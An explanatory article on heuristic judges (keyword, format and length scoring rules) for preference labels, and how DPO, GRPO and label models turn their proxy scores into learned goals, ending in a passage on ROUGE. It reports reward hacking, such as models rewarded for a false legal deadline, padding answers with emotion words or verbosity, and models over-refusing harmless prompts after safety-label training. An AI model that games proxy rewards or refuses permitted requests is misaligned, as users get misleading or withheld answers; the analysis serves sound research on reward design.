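# Heuristic judges for preference labels and how their scoring rules become learned goals

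## What a heuristic judge is and how its labels train a model

A heuristic judge is a hand-written scoring rule that ranks candidate answers to a prompt by features a program can check, such as expected keywords, headings and lists, or length. Developers use the rankings late in the development of language models, the systems behind chatbots. By then a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate good example answers. Developers want to shift it towards the better of the answers it can already write, which takes a great many comparisons between answers. A heuristic judge makes these comparisons with a few lines of code, faster and at lower cost than people can.

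The rule scores a text on surface features, which a program can count without understanding the text. The rule's author picks features that tend to go along with quality. For example, good practical advice usually mentions certain things, often comes in steps, and seldom fits in two lines. The resulting number is a proxy score because it stands in for the quality the author wants. Training turns this score into a target, and by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

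### An example: the landlord and the deposit

Suppose the prompt asks what to do when a landlord keeps a deposit. The author of the judge lists six keywords that a good answer ought to contain (say *deposit*, *deadline*, *inventory*, *photographs*, *letter* and *court*) and writes this rule:

$$S = 0.5 \times \text{share of keywords found} + 0.15\,[\text{heading}] + 0.15\,[\text{list}] + 0.2\,[\text{150 to 300 words}]$$

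Each square bracket equals 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, so the maximum score is 1. The model produces three candidate answers.

| Answer | Words | Keywords | Heading | List | Legal content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 3 of 6 | no | no | correct | 0.25 |
| B | 220 | 6 of 6 | yes | yes | states a false deadline | 1.00 |
| C | 160 | 4 of 6 | no | yes | correct | 0.68 |

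The rule is reasonable in ranking C above A. Many tenants would do the same, since C covers more ground and sets out the steps. But the word *deadline* adds a twelfth of a point whether or not the date beside it is right, and no term in $S$ depends on the law. The judge therefore ranks B first, C second and A last, whereas a lawyer would probably put B last.

### Why people write such rules

The most obvious reason to use a heuristic judge is its low cost. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, used short hand-written labelling rules because human preference data is so expensive to collect. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, compared the cost of scoring programs with that of an LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. They had a language model write 80 small scoring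 programs from a list of ten criteria, kept the most accurate ones, and used their combined votes to label 20,000 pairs of answers. Writing the programs cost \$7.21, while labelling the same pairs with OpenAI's GPT-4 would have cost an estimated \$363.97. A second batch would cost as much again with GPT-4, but the programs run on an ordinary processor for no further fee. Scoring programs are also faster. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, measured an average of 0.0088 seconds per comparison for their programs and 1.688 seconds for an LLM judge, a 192-fold difference.

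In both projects, a language model wrote the code. Each finished program is still a fixed rule over checkable features, and it behaves in training as a hand-written rule would.

Another advantage of heuristic judges is that they give the same text the same score every time. A program that scores each answer separately also cannot favour the one it reads first, whereas LLM judges often do. When Huang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers of matched quality, the LLM judges they tested changed their verdict in 40% to 94% of cases, and the programs never did. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) sought the same repeatability for a related task, grading how relevant documents are to a search query. Their programs return identical labels on every run, for a one-time cost of \$0.17 to \$0.49 per search topic.

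People can also read the rule and repair it. Dhole and colleagues found that one generated function for medical answers declared a maximum score of 20 although its parts added up to 19, an error that people can see in a program but not in a neural network's weights. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent edit their programs, partly to remove bonuses for numbered lists, bullets and headers. Adding extra formatting to one answer changed the verdict in 23.1% of cases before the edit and 13.7% after it. But the answer with extra formatting won 53.3% of comparisons after the edit, up from 48.9%, so the edit made the verdicts more consistent without making them less favorable to formatting.

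A rule's omissions are harder to notice than the features it counts. One of Huang and colleagues' ten criteria treats specific names, dates and numbers as signs of factual reliability. A program that followed it could well credit answer B for its deadline, even though the deadline is false.

Such rules still carry real information about quality. The programs agreed with the reference labels on 78% of pairs across five datasets, compared with 86% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. A model trained on the programs' labels did worse than one trained on GPT-4's labels on new pairs from the same dataset (92.2% against 97.2%), but better on RewardBench, a separate test of picking the better answer (55.8 against 52.2). Problems arise when a model also learns from the information in the rules' labels that is unrelated to quality.

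### From scores to preference pairs

The language model in training is called the policy. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy drifts from it.

A judge's scores can train the policy either as labels on pairs of answers or directly as a reward. To make the labels, the developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and forms preference pairs of one *chosen* and one *rejected* answer. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recipe, in which the highest-scoring answer is chosen, the lowest-scoring is rejected, and ties are broken at random. Its scores came from an LLM judge, but any grader's scores can be turned into pairs the same way. *Learning How to Cube* (2026),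 which trains a model to split logic formulas into easier pieces, uses a fixed scoring function to pick the winner of every pair.

The usual link between pairs and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

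Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 0.75 gives 0.68. The older method trains a separate network, the reward model, to assign rewards that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

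Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, treats the policy itself as a statement about rewards. If the policy gives an answer more probability than the reference policy did, the answer has a positive implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. Putting that quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

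$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,(\log O - \log O_{\text{ref}}), \qquad O = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $O$ is the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one under the policy, and $O_{\text{ref}}$ is the same odds under the reference policy, so $m$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's implicit reward exceeds the rejected answer's.

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, which is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly.

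The three deposit answers make three pairs: B over A, B over C, and C over A. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, so a training step that raises B's log-probability raises the heading, the list and the sentence with the false deadline together. B is the chosen answer in both pairs that contain it, so both train the policy towards the false deadline and away from the correct answers A and C. The third pair doesn't train the policy towards a legal error, but it does favour a longer text with a list.

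Over a whole dataset, the model probably learns to use headings, lists and a certain length more than it learns any particular false statement. These features recur in the preferred responses, so they are the habits most likely to carry over to new prompts, whereas each false statement is tied to a single prompt. Whether a statement is true has no systematic effect on which response is preferred.

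### What a label leaves out

B beats A by 0.75, C beats A by 0.43, and B beats C by 0.32, but each label records only a winner and a loser. A lead of a single keyword, or 0.08, would produce the same kind of label. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the standard DPO loss also uses the direction of a preference and ignores its strength. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so $m$ is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, regardless of the judge's margin.

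Some methods restore part of the information about the margin. Huang and colleagues' programs abstain when two scores are too close. A search sets the threshold between 0 and 0.14 on a scale of 0 to 1, and all three deposit pairs would clear it. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) uses soft labels, which are probabilities instead of a plain win or loss, and notes that the Bradley-Terry formula can turn a reward model's scores into such probabilities. Applied to the deposit scores, the formula would label B over A as 0.68 and B over C as 0.58.

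Labels, including soft ones, also leave out the reason for a preference. B's lead of 0.75 over A consists of 0.25 for keywords, 0.15 for the heading, 0.15 for the list and 0.2 for length, but the policy receives only two texts and a label, and the texts differ in hundreds of ways that could explain the label. A model can learn the wrong difference even when the labels measure something worthwhile. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) formed DPO pairs from scores for factual precision. Answers with fewer unsupported statements also tended to be shorter, so the chosen answers were more often the short ones, and the model trained with DPO learned to write much shorter answers. Accepting only pairs of similar length fixed this. Weaker models seem especially prone to such shortcuts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues,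 2024) compared three sizes of one model family and found that length alone accounted for far more of the implicit reward in the smallest.

Matching pairs on a known feature helps only with that feature. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a filter that drops any pair in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. By word count, the filter would drop B over A (a ratio of 2.4) and C over A (1.8). It would keep B over C (1.4), so the false deadline would remain in the training data.

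### The score as a direct reward

The other way to use a judge doesn't need pairs. The policy writes an answer, the program scores it, and the score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, commonly with PPO or GRPO. *HUOZIIME* (2026) uses GRPO with rule-based scores to train a text-input assistant. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group. If A, B and C formed a group, subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation would give them about −1.3, +1.2 and +0.1. Training would push the policy strongly towards B and away from A, and only very slightly towards C.

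Left alone, such a process would drive the policy to whatever scores highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[S(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the trained policy $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence.

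This objective has exactly one best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{S(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy keeps the old probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. For any two answers $Z$ cancels, and the odds of B against A change by a factor of $e^{0.75/\beta}$. That is about 4.5 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 1,800 at $\beta = 0.1$.

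How much this matters depends on the probabilities the policy starts with. Suppose the reference policy chooses only among the three answers and gives the false one a probability of 10%.

| | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, plain) | 50% | 26% | 0.2% |
| B (false deadline) | 10% | 24% | 85% |
| C (correct, with a list) | 40% | 50% | 14% |
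| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.15 nats | 1.67 nats |

With the stronger penalty, a tenant still gets correct advice three times in four, though the share of answers with the false deadline more than doubles. With the weaker penalty, the model gives the false deadline in 85% of its answers, and its average score rises from 0.50 to 0.95. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book on another family of generative models, describes the general pattern, in which a smaller $\beta$ moves the policy further from its reference, reduces its variety and makes reward hacking (raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the intended goal) more likely.

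The optimum depends only on the ratio of the score to $\beta$. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same number does not change the optimum. If an author rewrites the deposit rule to give marks out of 100 instead of out of 1 without changing $\beta$, the penalty for drift becomes a hundredth as strong relative to the score.

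A direct reward keeps the margin between two responses' scores, which a preference label discards. It still reduces every reason for a score to a single sum, and in current training recipes much of that sum can come from form. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives answers to school mathematics problems 2.0 points for a correct final answer, 0.5 each for the required tags, the expected format and the presence of a number, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning section and a non-empty answer section. A wrong answer that meets all the other criteria can collect 1.7 of the 3.7 points, though correctness still carries the largest weight. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an automatic search for reward functions in which three of the top five counted structural features of the model's reasoning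 and never checked the answer. One of those three added 3.0 points for any reasoning of at least three lines.

A model can exploit word matching in a different way. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model had to name the emotions a person showed in a video and was rewarded for matches with a reference list. Extra guesses did not lower the reward, so the model began writing long strings of emotion words to raise its chance of a match, and the developers had to add a penalty for length. The deposit rule has the same weakness, since an answer could list all six keywords in its first line without giving any useful information about them.

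Developers also add simple rules to keep models from exploiting another grader. *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write step-by-step instructions, uses a yes-or-no grade as the main reward and a second reward that keeps answers close to the length of a reference text. Without the length reward, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote answers 1.53 times as long as the references, and its benchmark score rose from 48.6 to 67.0. The paper attributes that gain to verbosity and keeps the length rule in its main runs. A crude length rule can therefore protect against a flaw in another part of the reward. When rules do all the grading, Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trigger the checks in their scoring programs without meeting the intention behind them, especially if developers use the programs as rewards in reinforcement learning.

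### Why a perfectly consistent rule is a problem for DPO

Under ideal conditions, training with DPO on soft labels gives the same result as using the score directly as a reward. The soft label for B over A is 0.68, which came from putting the score gap of 0.75 into the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO with that label reaches its lowest loss when $\sigma(m) = 0.68$, which means $m = 0.75$. Since $m$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of B against A, the odds change by a factor of $e^{0.75/\beta}$, the same factor as under the direct reward.

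A heuristic judge, however, picks B every time, which amounts to a label of 1 rather than 0.68. No finite $m$ satisfies $\sigma(m) = 1$, so the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows. At $\beta = 0.1$, training directly on the reward reaches its optimum when B's odds have risen 1,800-fold, where the pull towards B exactly balances the penalty for drift. At that point, DPO with the hard label still pushes towards B with about two thirds of its initial force.

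Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one answer always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the best policy then gives the losing answer probability zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. As preferences approach certainty, the reference policy constrains the best policy less. This argument applies to the optimum, and a real training run stops well short of it. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one ordinary restraint, but the length of the run then determines how far the policy drifts, which $\beta$ was supposed to control.

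They also tried it on toy problems. In one, the data consisted of three answers and three consistent labels: the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the first beats the third. The deposit data has the same structure, with B on top. DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every penalty strength they tested. In another run, the probability of an answer that never won a comparison fell to zero. In the deposit data, the answer that never wins is A, which is short and correct.

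Human labels can cause the same trouble, because a dataset often records only one verdict per pair. If 80% of people prefer one answer, a single verdict may still make it look like a certain winner. Collecting more human labels would correct the estimate, because the other 20% would show up and a finite $m$ would fit the data best. A heuristic judge is attractive because it is repeatable, but it returns the same order each time, so asking it again adds no disagreement to limit $m$ in DPO. It also can't produce the circular preferences (B over C, C over A, A over B) that people sometimes do, because it ranks answers by a single score.

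This is less of a problem with an explicit reward model. When labels are certain, the ideal rewards are also infinite, but in practice reward models never reach them, partly because developers regularise the models by adding terms that discourage extreme values. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects the policy, and that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model.

Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation, or IPO. It replaces DPO's loss, which always rewards a wider gap, with a squared error around a fixed target. Writing $h$ for the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one, and $\tau$ for the strength of the penalty (the role that $\beta$ plays in DPO), the loss for one pair is

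$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The loss now penalizes going past the target as much as falling short of it. If B over A were the only pair, B's odds would rise by a factor of 2.7 at $\tau = 0.5$ and of 148 at $\tau = 0.1$, and then stop. In the toy problem with three answers, IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong. IPO gets no more information than DPO about why B won, and it sets the same target for a pair whose scores differ by 0.08 as for one whose scores differ by 0.75. The false deadline still becomes more likely, but the developer can choose by how much.

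The experiments in that paper use a handful of abstract options and no language model. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues ran a larger test with human preference data instead of a fixed rule. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method at seven settings of $\beta$. IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same setting. It was also less prone to over-optimisation, where further training makes the answers worse, and showed little or none at the largest model size.

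## Nine labelling rules tested against human preferences

How much a model gains from a rule's labels depends first on how often those labels are right. Hauptvogel and colleagues measured this for nine simple rules by comparing the rules' choices with preferences that people or GPT-4 had already recorded in four datasets. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful and less harmful reply in about 169,000 pairs. For MT-Bench, human judges, mostly graduate students, compared about 3,300 pairs of answers from six models. The other two datasets are versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. The original ranks the answers by GPT-4's overall score, and a recalculated version ranks them by the average of its separate ratings for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

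### Coverage and accuracy

Each rule is a labelling function, a short program that either returns a label or abstains. The term comes from *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), a system for labelling training data without human annotators, built mainly for tasks such as extracting facts from text. One of its functions reads a medical sentence that mentions a chemical and a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the two, the function returns true when the chemical comes first and false when the disease does. Otherwise it abstains.

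Each of Hauptvogel and colleagues' rules compares two answers on a feature and picks one of them. A rule abstains if the answers tie on that feature, or if their values pass a cutoff beyond which the feature seemed uninformative in a sample of the data. Coverage is the share of pairs that a rule decides, and accuracy is the share of those decisions that match the recorded preference.

| The rule picks the answer with | HH-RLHF coverage | HH-RLHF accuracy | MT-Bench coverage | MT-Bench accuracy |
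|---|---|---|---|---|
| greater length | 88.5% | 52.4% | 95.3% | 70.0% |
| harder text (by a readability formula) | 74.5% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| less varied vocabulary | 50.8% | 53.7% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| more positive sentiment | 83.7% | 52.4% | 69.9% | 59.4% |
| more numbers | 7.0% | 53.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| better matches to lists of text patterns | 27.9% | 54.4% | 30.6% | 58.5% |
| fewer offensive words | 1.3% | 60.0% | not used | not used |
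| fewer harmful words | 4.4% | 57.8% | not used | not used |
| fewer vulgar words | 1.9% | 57.3% | not used | not used |

The text patterns are regular expressions that GPT-4 proposed, such as phrases of uncertainty for rejected answers and lists of pros and cons for chosen ones. The researchers kept a pattern if it was at least 10% more frequent in one group than in the other.

On HH-RLHF, chosen answers are longer on average than rejected ones, and the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Yet the length rule is right on only 52.4% of the pairs it decides. With thousands of pairs, a significance test can detect a difference in averages that hardly helps predict which answer was chosen in any single pair.

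The offensive-word rule has the highest measured accuracy, but it decides only 1.3% of the 14,472 pairs in the sample, or about 190, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. It also improves little on a coin toss, getting about one more pair right in every 750, while the less accurate length rule gets about one more right in every 48.

HH-RLHF labels are hard to predict. Even a reward model trained on 14,472 of the dataset's human labels scored only 59.5% on new pairs, so 52.4% should be compared with roughly 60%, not 100%. Hauptvogel and colleagues suggest that human judgements are too complex for simple heuristics to capture, and that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict. On the recalculated UltraFeedback data, the length rule reached 67% and the numbers rule 72%. But people also labelled MT-Bench, and the length rule did even better there. This is probably because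 MT-Bench's six models differ greatly in ability, and the better model often also wrote the longer answer.

### How the label model weighs the rules

When several rules vote on a pair, Snorkel's label model combines the votes into a probability. Let $v_j$ be +1 if rule $j$ picks the first answer, −1 if it picks the second and 0 if it abstains, and let $a_j$ be the rule's accuracy. If the rules make their errors independently and neither position is favoured in advance, then

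$$P(\text{first answer is better}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j v_j\Big), \qquad w_j = \log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

A rule that is right half the time has a weight of zero. At the accuracies in the table, the length rule would have a weight of 0.09 on HH-RLHF and 0.85 on MT-Bench. On HH-RLHF, the offensive-word rule would have a weight of 0.41, more than four rules like length combined.

The label model can estimate the rules' accuracies without any correct labels, because accurate rules agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. For two independent rules with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate equals $(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$. Three rules give three such equations for three unknowns. Suppose the difference is 0.24 for rules 1 and 2, 0.12 for rules 1 and 3, and 0.08 for rules 2 and 3. Then $(2a_1-1)^2 = 0.24 \times 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36$, so the first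 rule is right 80% of the time, assuming it is better than chance. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) extends this to many rules at once, but its method requires knowing which rules depend on one another.

HH-RLHF gives the method almost no usable signal. If the length and sentiment rules made independent errors, they would agree on 50.1% of the pairs that both decide, and 14,472 pairs are too few to distinguish that from 50%. Any agreement large enough to notice must come from features that vary together. Longer answers, for example, repeat more words, which lowers the vocabulary score, and they have room for more numbers. The *Snorkel* paper describes an extreme case of this problem, in which five rules always vote alike and are right 50% of the time, while five independent rules are each right 99% of the time. A label model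 that assumes independence estimates 100% accuracy for the identical rules and 50% for the independent ones. Snorkel can search for such dependencies and correct for them.

Hauptvogel and colleagues' results suggest that something similar but less severe happened to them. In one run on HH-RLHF, the label model assigned at least 90% confidence to 67,176 of 137,484 pairs, nearly half. Even if all nine rules agreed on a pair and their errors were independent, the accuracies in the table would justify only 85% confidence. The label model was right on about 53% of pairs.

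Combining the rules also gained little over length alone. If a coin flip decides the pairs on which the length rule abstains, length alone is right on 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs and 69.0% of MT-Bench pairs. The label model, which combines the rules, is right on 53.2% and 67.8%.

### Why the errors do not average out

Labels that are right 52.4% of the time can affect a model very differently depending on where the errors fall. Suppose someone flips 47.6% of a set of correct labels at random. Slightly more than half the labels for any kind of answer would still be correct. With enough data the flips would cancel out, but a model would need roughly 450 times as many pairs to learn as well as it would from the original labels.

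The length rule's errors don't average out over many pairs, because the rule is wrong whenever the better answer is shorter. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly has learned to measure length, so it will agree with people on 52.4% of the pairs that the rule decides, however many pairs it trains on. A policy trained on this reward would move towards longer answers.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same distinction for human labels: neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random error, but systematic error pushes them in one direction, and standard training does not remove it. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested both kinds of error on HH-RLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They flipped labels at random in some runs and by length in others, so that the data favoured shorter answers. Dr. DPO, a method designed to withstand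 noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO once the length-based flips reached 20%. Their own method gives less weight to pairs whose preference margin collapses under a small change to the model. It held up better, though its accuracy also declined as the flips increased.

In one example from HH-RLHF, the prompt asked what year Nebraska joined the union. The human annotator chose the answer "1867", but the label model chose the other answer, "What year?" Hauptvogel and colleagues note that none of their rules checks whether an answer is correct.

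### What the labels did to reward models

To see whether the rules' labels were useful anyway, the researchers trained reward models on a tenth of each dataset with its original labels. They then added pairs labelled by the label model, up to about nine for every original pair. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and is usually close to accuracy when the two outcomes are about equally common.

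| Dataset | Original labels only | All rule-based labels added | Label model's accuracy | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59.5 | 52.1 | 53.0% | 59.5 (none added) |
| UltraFeedback, original | 64.3 | 58.3 | 56.6% | 64.7 (476 added) |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated | 71.6 | 65.6 | 64.5% | 73.5 (692 added) |

With all the rule-based labels added, each reward model ended within two points of the label model's accuracy. This would be expected if the reward models had learned the rules and largely lost what the original labels taught them. Adding only the most confident labels helped on the two UltraFeedback datasets, but on HH-RLHF, adding even the 956 most confident labels lowered the score to 57.7.

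The rules helped more when original labels were scarce. With only 2% of each dataset, adding the best selection of rule-based labels raised the scores from 53.8 to 54.7 on HH-RLHF, from 58.1 to 60.8 on the original UltraFeedback and from 65.1 to 68.3 on the recalculated version. All three reward models had started within two points of the label model's accuracy, so the added labels could do little harm.

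MT-Bench doesn't fit this pattern. For this dataset, Hauptvogel and colleagues generated about 24,000 new pairs of answers with two small models and labelled them with the rules. The reward model trained on 898 original pairs scored 71.2, already above the label model's 67.8%, but all 13 runs with added pairs did better, up to 78.2. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size, because the test set had only 386 pairs and the scores varied erratically, from 77.3 with 1,902 added pairs to 71.7 with 4,372. The researchers did not train a language model with any of these reward models, so the experiment measures the rules' effect on reward models, not on a chatbot's answers.

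### The keyword rules that reversed

The three rules about bad words exist only for HH-RLHF because the tendency for such words to appear more often in rejected answers did not hold elsewhere. In the HH-RLHF sample, words from the harmful list appeared 616 times in chosen answers and 779 times in rejected ones. In the recalculated UltraFeedback data, which GPT-4 had labelled, they appeared more often in chosen answers, 317 times against 238. The vulgar list also reversed, with 285 uses in chosen answers and 402 in rejected ones in HH-RLHF, but 101 and 70 in the recalculated UltraFeedback data. The offensive list showed no clear difference on either version of UltraFeedback.

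The most likely reason is that the datasets were labelled by different criteria. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to avoid harmful replies, while the UltraFeedback ratings cover qualities such as following instructions and telling the truth. Length may also matter, because these are raw counts and the answers GPT-4 chose were longer.

A rule that followed the UltraFeedback counts would have favoured the answer with more harmful words. Hauptvogel and colleagues decided against writing one because the words were rare and they did not believe the pattern would hold on new data. They also preferred not to treat negative words as a good sign. A program that picked rules only by their accuracy on past labels, without understanding what the words meant, could well have included it.

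### Checking what a rule does

A hand-written rule is easy to read, but its text doesn't show how much it affects the result. *METACURATE* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examined a hand-written filter that picks transcripts of coding agents (language models that edit and test software over many steps) as training examples for other models. A language model scores each transcript from −2 to +2 on six criteria. On each of two criteria, it gave all 200 transcripts nearly the same score, so removing either criterion barely changed the ranking. One was meant to score how the agent's work relates to a reference solution, but the scoring model had not received any. Similarly, if every candidate answer had a heading, the deposit rule's 0.15 points for headings would raise all scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

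How a filter combines its criterion scores also affects which transcripts it ranks highest. Kim and colleagues kept the scores fixed and tried five plausible ways of combining them. Depending on the pair, two methods shared about 20 to 41 of their top 50 transcripts.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) record how each label was produced. A language model first answers set questions about a prompt and a reply, such as whether the topic is sensitive, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the reply is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules turn these answers into a verdict. For example, a refusal counts as justified if the topic is sensitive and the request asks for a method or steps. A fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which of two replies to prefer. The method abstains if no rule applies or if the verdicts tie,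 which removed 16 of 481 pairs. Anyone can recompute the remaining 465 labels from the stored answers without calling the language model again, and a logic solver confirmed that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts.

The attributes can still be wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared them with the majority view of six human raters on 200 prompts. The language model matched the raters on whether a prompt asks for actionable steps in 76% of the cases it could answer, and all 43 errors were false positives. If a user asks about a sensitive topic for study and doesn't want instructions, one such error changes the rules' verdict on a refusal from unjustified to justified.

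Errors of this kind can reach the trained model. In an earlier version, the language model judged the prompt separately with each reply, and in 291 of the 481 pairs it described the same prompt differently for the two replies. Using one description per prompt reversed 65 of the 465 labels. Both the old and new labels were fully reproducible, and Lyu and Rahmani trained the same model with DPO separately on each set. The model refused 43.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts after training on the old labels and 40.8% after training on the new ones.

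### Rules extracted from preferences

The results are better when a language model writes the rules and also judges whether an answer meets them. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) gave 256 pairs from UltraFeedback to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and had it explain why the chosen answer won. The model then extracted rules from its own reasoning and merged duplicates, leaving 25. When a rule distinguished the two answers in a pair, it agreed with the recorded preference 67% to 86% of the time, depending on the rule, compared with 57% for Hauptvogel and colleagues' length rule on the original UltraFeedback labels. The most accurate of the 25 is to check answers against the given context and avoid unsupported claims, which a word count can't measure. Others are closer to the deposit rule, such as one calling for numbered points and clear sections.

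During reinforcement learning, a smaller language model decides for each rule whether an answer satisfies it. The share of satisfied rules, $r_{\text{rules}}$, is rescaled and added to the score of an ordinary reward model, $r_{\text{learned}}$:

$$r = (10\, r_{\text{rules}} - 7.5) + r_{\text{learned}} - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

The resulting model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for length, compared with 16.8% for the best model trained without the rules. Wang and Xiong also looked for reward hacking by training for two passes over the data. After step 52, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts began to fall for the model trained with only the learned reward, but not for the one trained with the added rules. Each of these checks used only 128 prompts.

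Unlike a hand-written score, this reward uses a language model to judge the meaning of each rule, and the learned reward still supplies part of the signal. It is also less repeatable than a program. When Wang and Xiong asked the judging model the same question 100 times with random sampling, it gave its more common answer 84% of the time on average. They regard this as consistent enough for a reward, and they turned random sampling off for the judging model during training.

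Length still accounts for some of the benefit. The judging model marks a rule as satisfied only if the answer is also concise, so all 25 rules penalise long-winded answers. In two further runs, Wang and Xiong removed this condition, the rescaling or both, and the win rate against GPT-4 fell to 14.5% and 16.5%, slightly below the best model without rules. A comparison model with no extracted rules, but with settings chosen to limit length, also kept its win rate on UltraFeedback through the second pass, although it stayed about five points behind on AlpacaEval.

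## Word overlap as a reward for summaries

Researchers were training models on simple scoring rules years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and one of the earliest well-documented failures involved news summaries. The rule was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for evaluating summarisation programs. ROUGE scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person, so it is a keyword-coverage rule that takes its keywords from the reference.

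### How ROUGE scores a sentence

ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the candidate summary. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. If word $w$ appears $c_w$ times in the candidate and $r_w$ times in the reference, then

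$$\text{ROUGE-1 recall} = \frac{\sum_w \min(c_w, r_w)}{\sum_w r_w}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of LCS}}{\sum_w r_w}$$

Suppose the reference is "The court ordered the landlord to return the deposit", which has nine words.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| A judge told the landlord to repay the deposit. | 5/9 = 56% | 5/9 = 56% |
| The deposit ordered the court to return the landlord. | 9/9 = 100% | 6/9 = 67% |
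| The court ordered the. Landlord to return. The deposit. | 9/9 = 100% | 9/9 = 100% |

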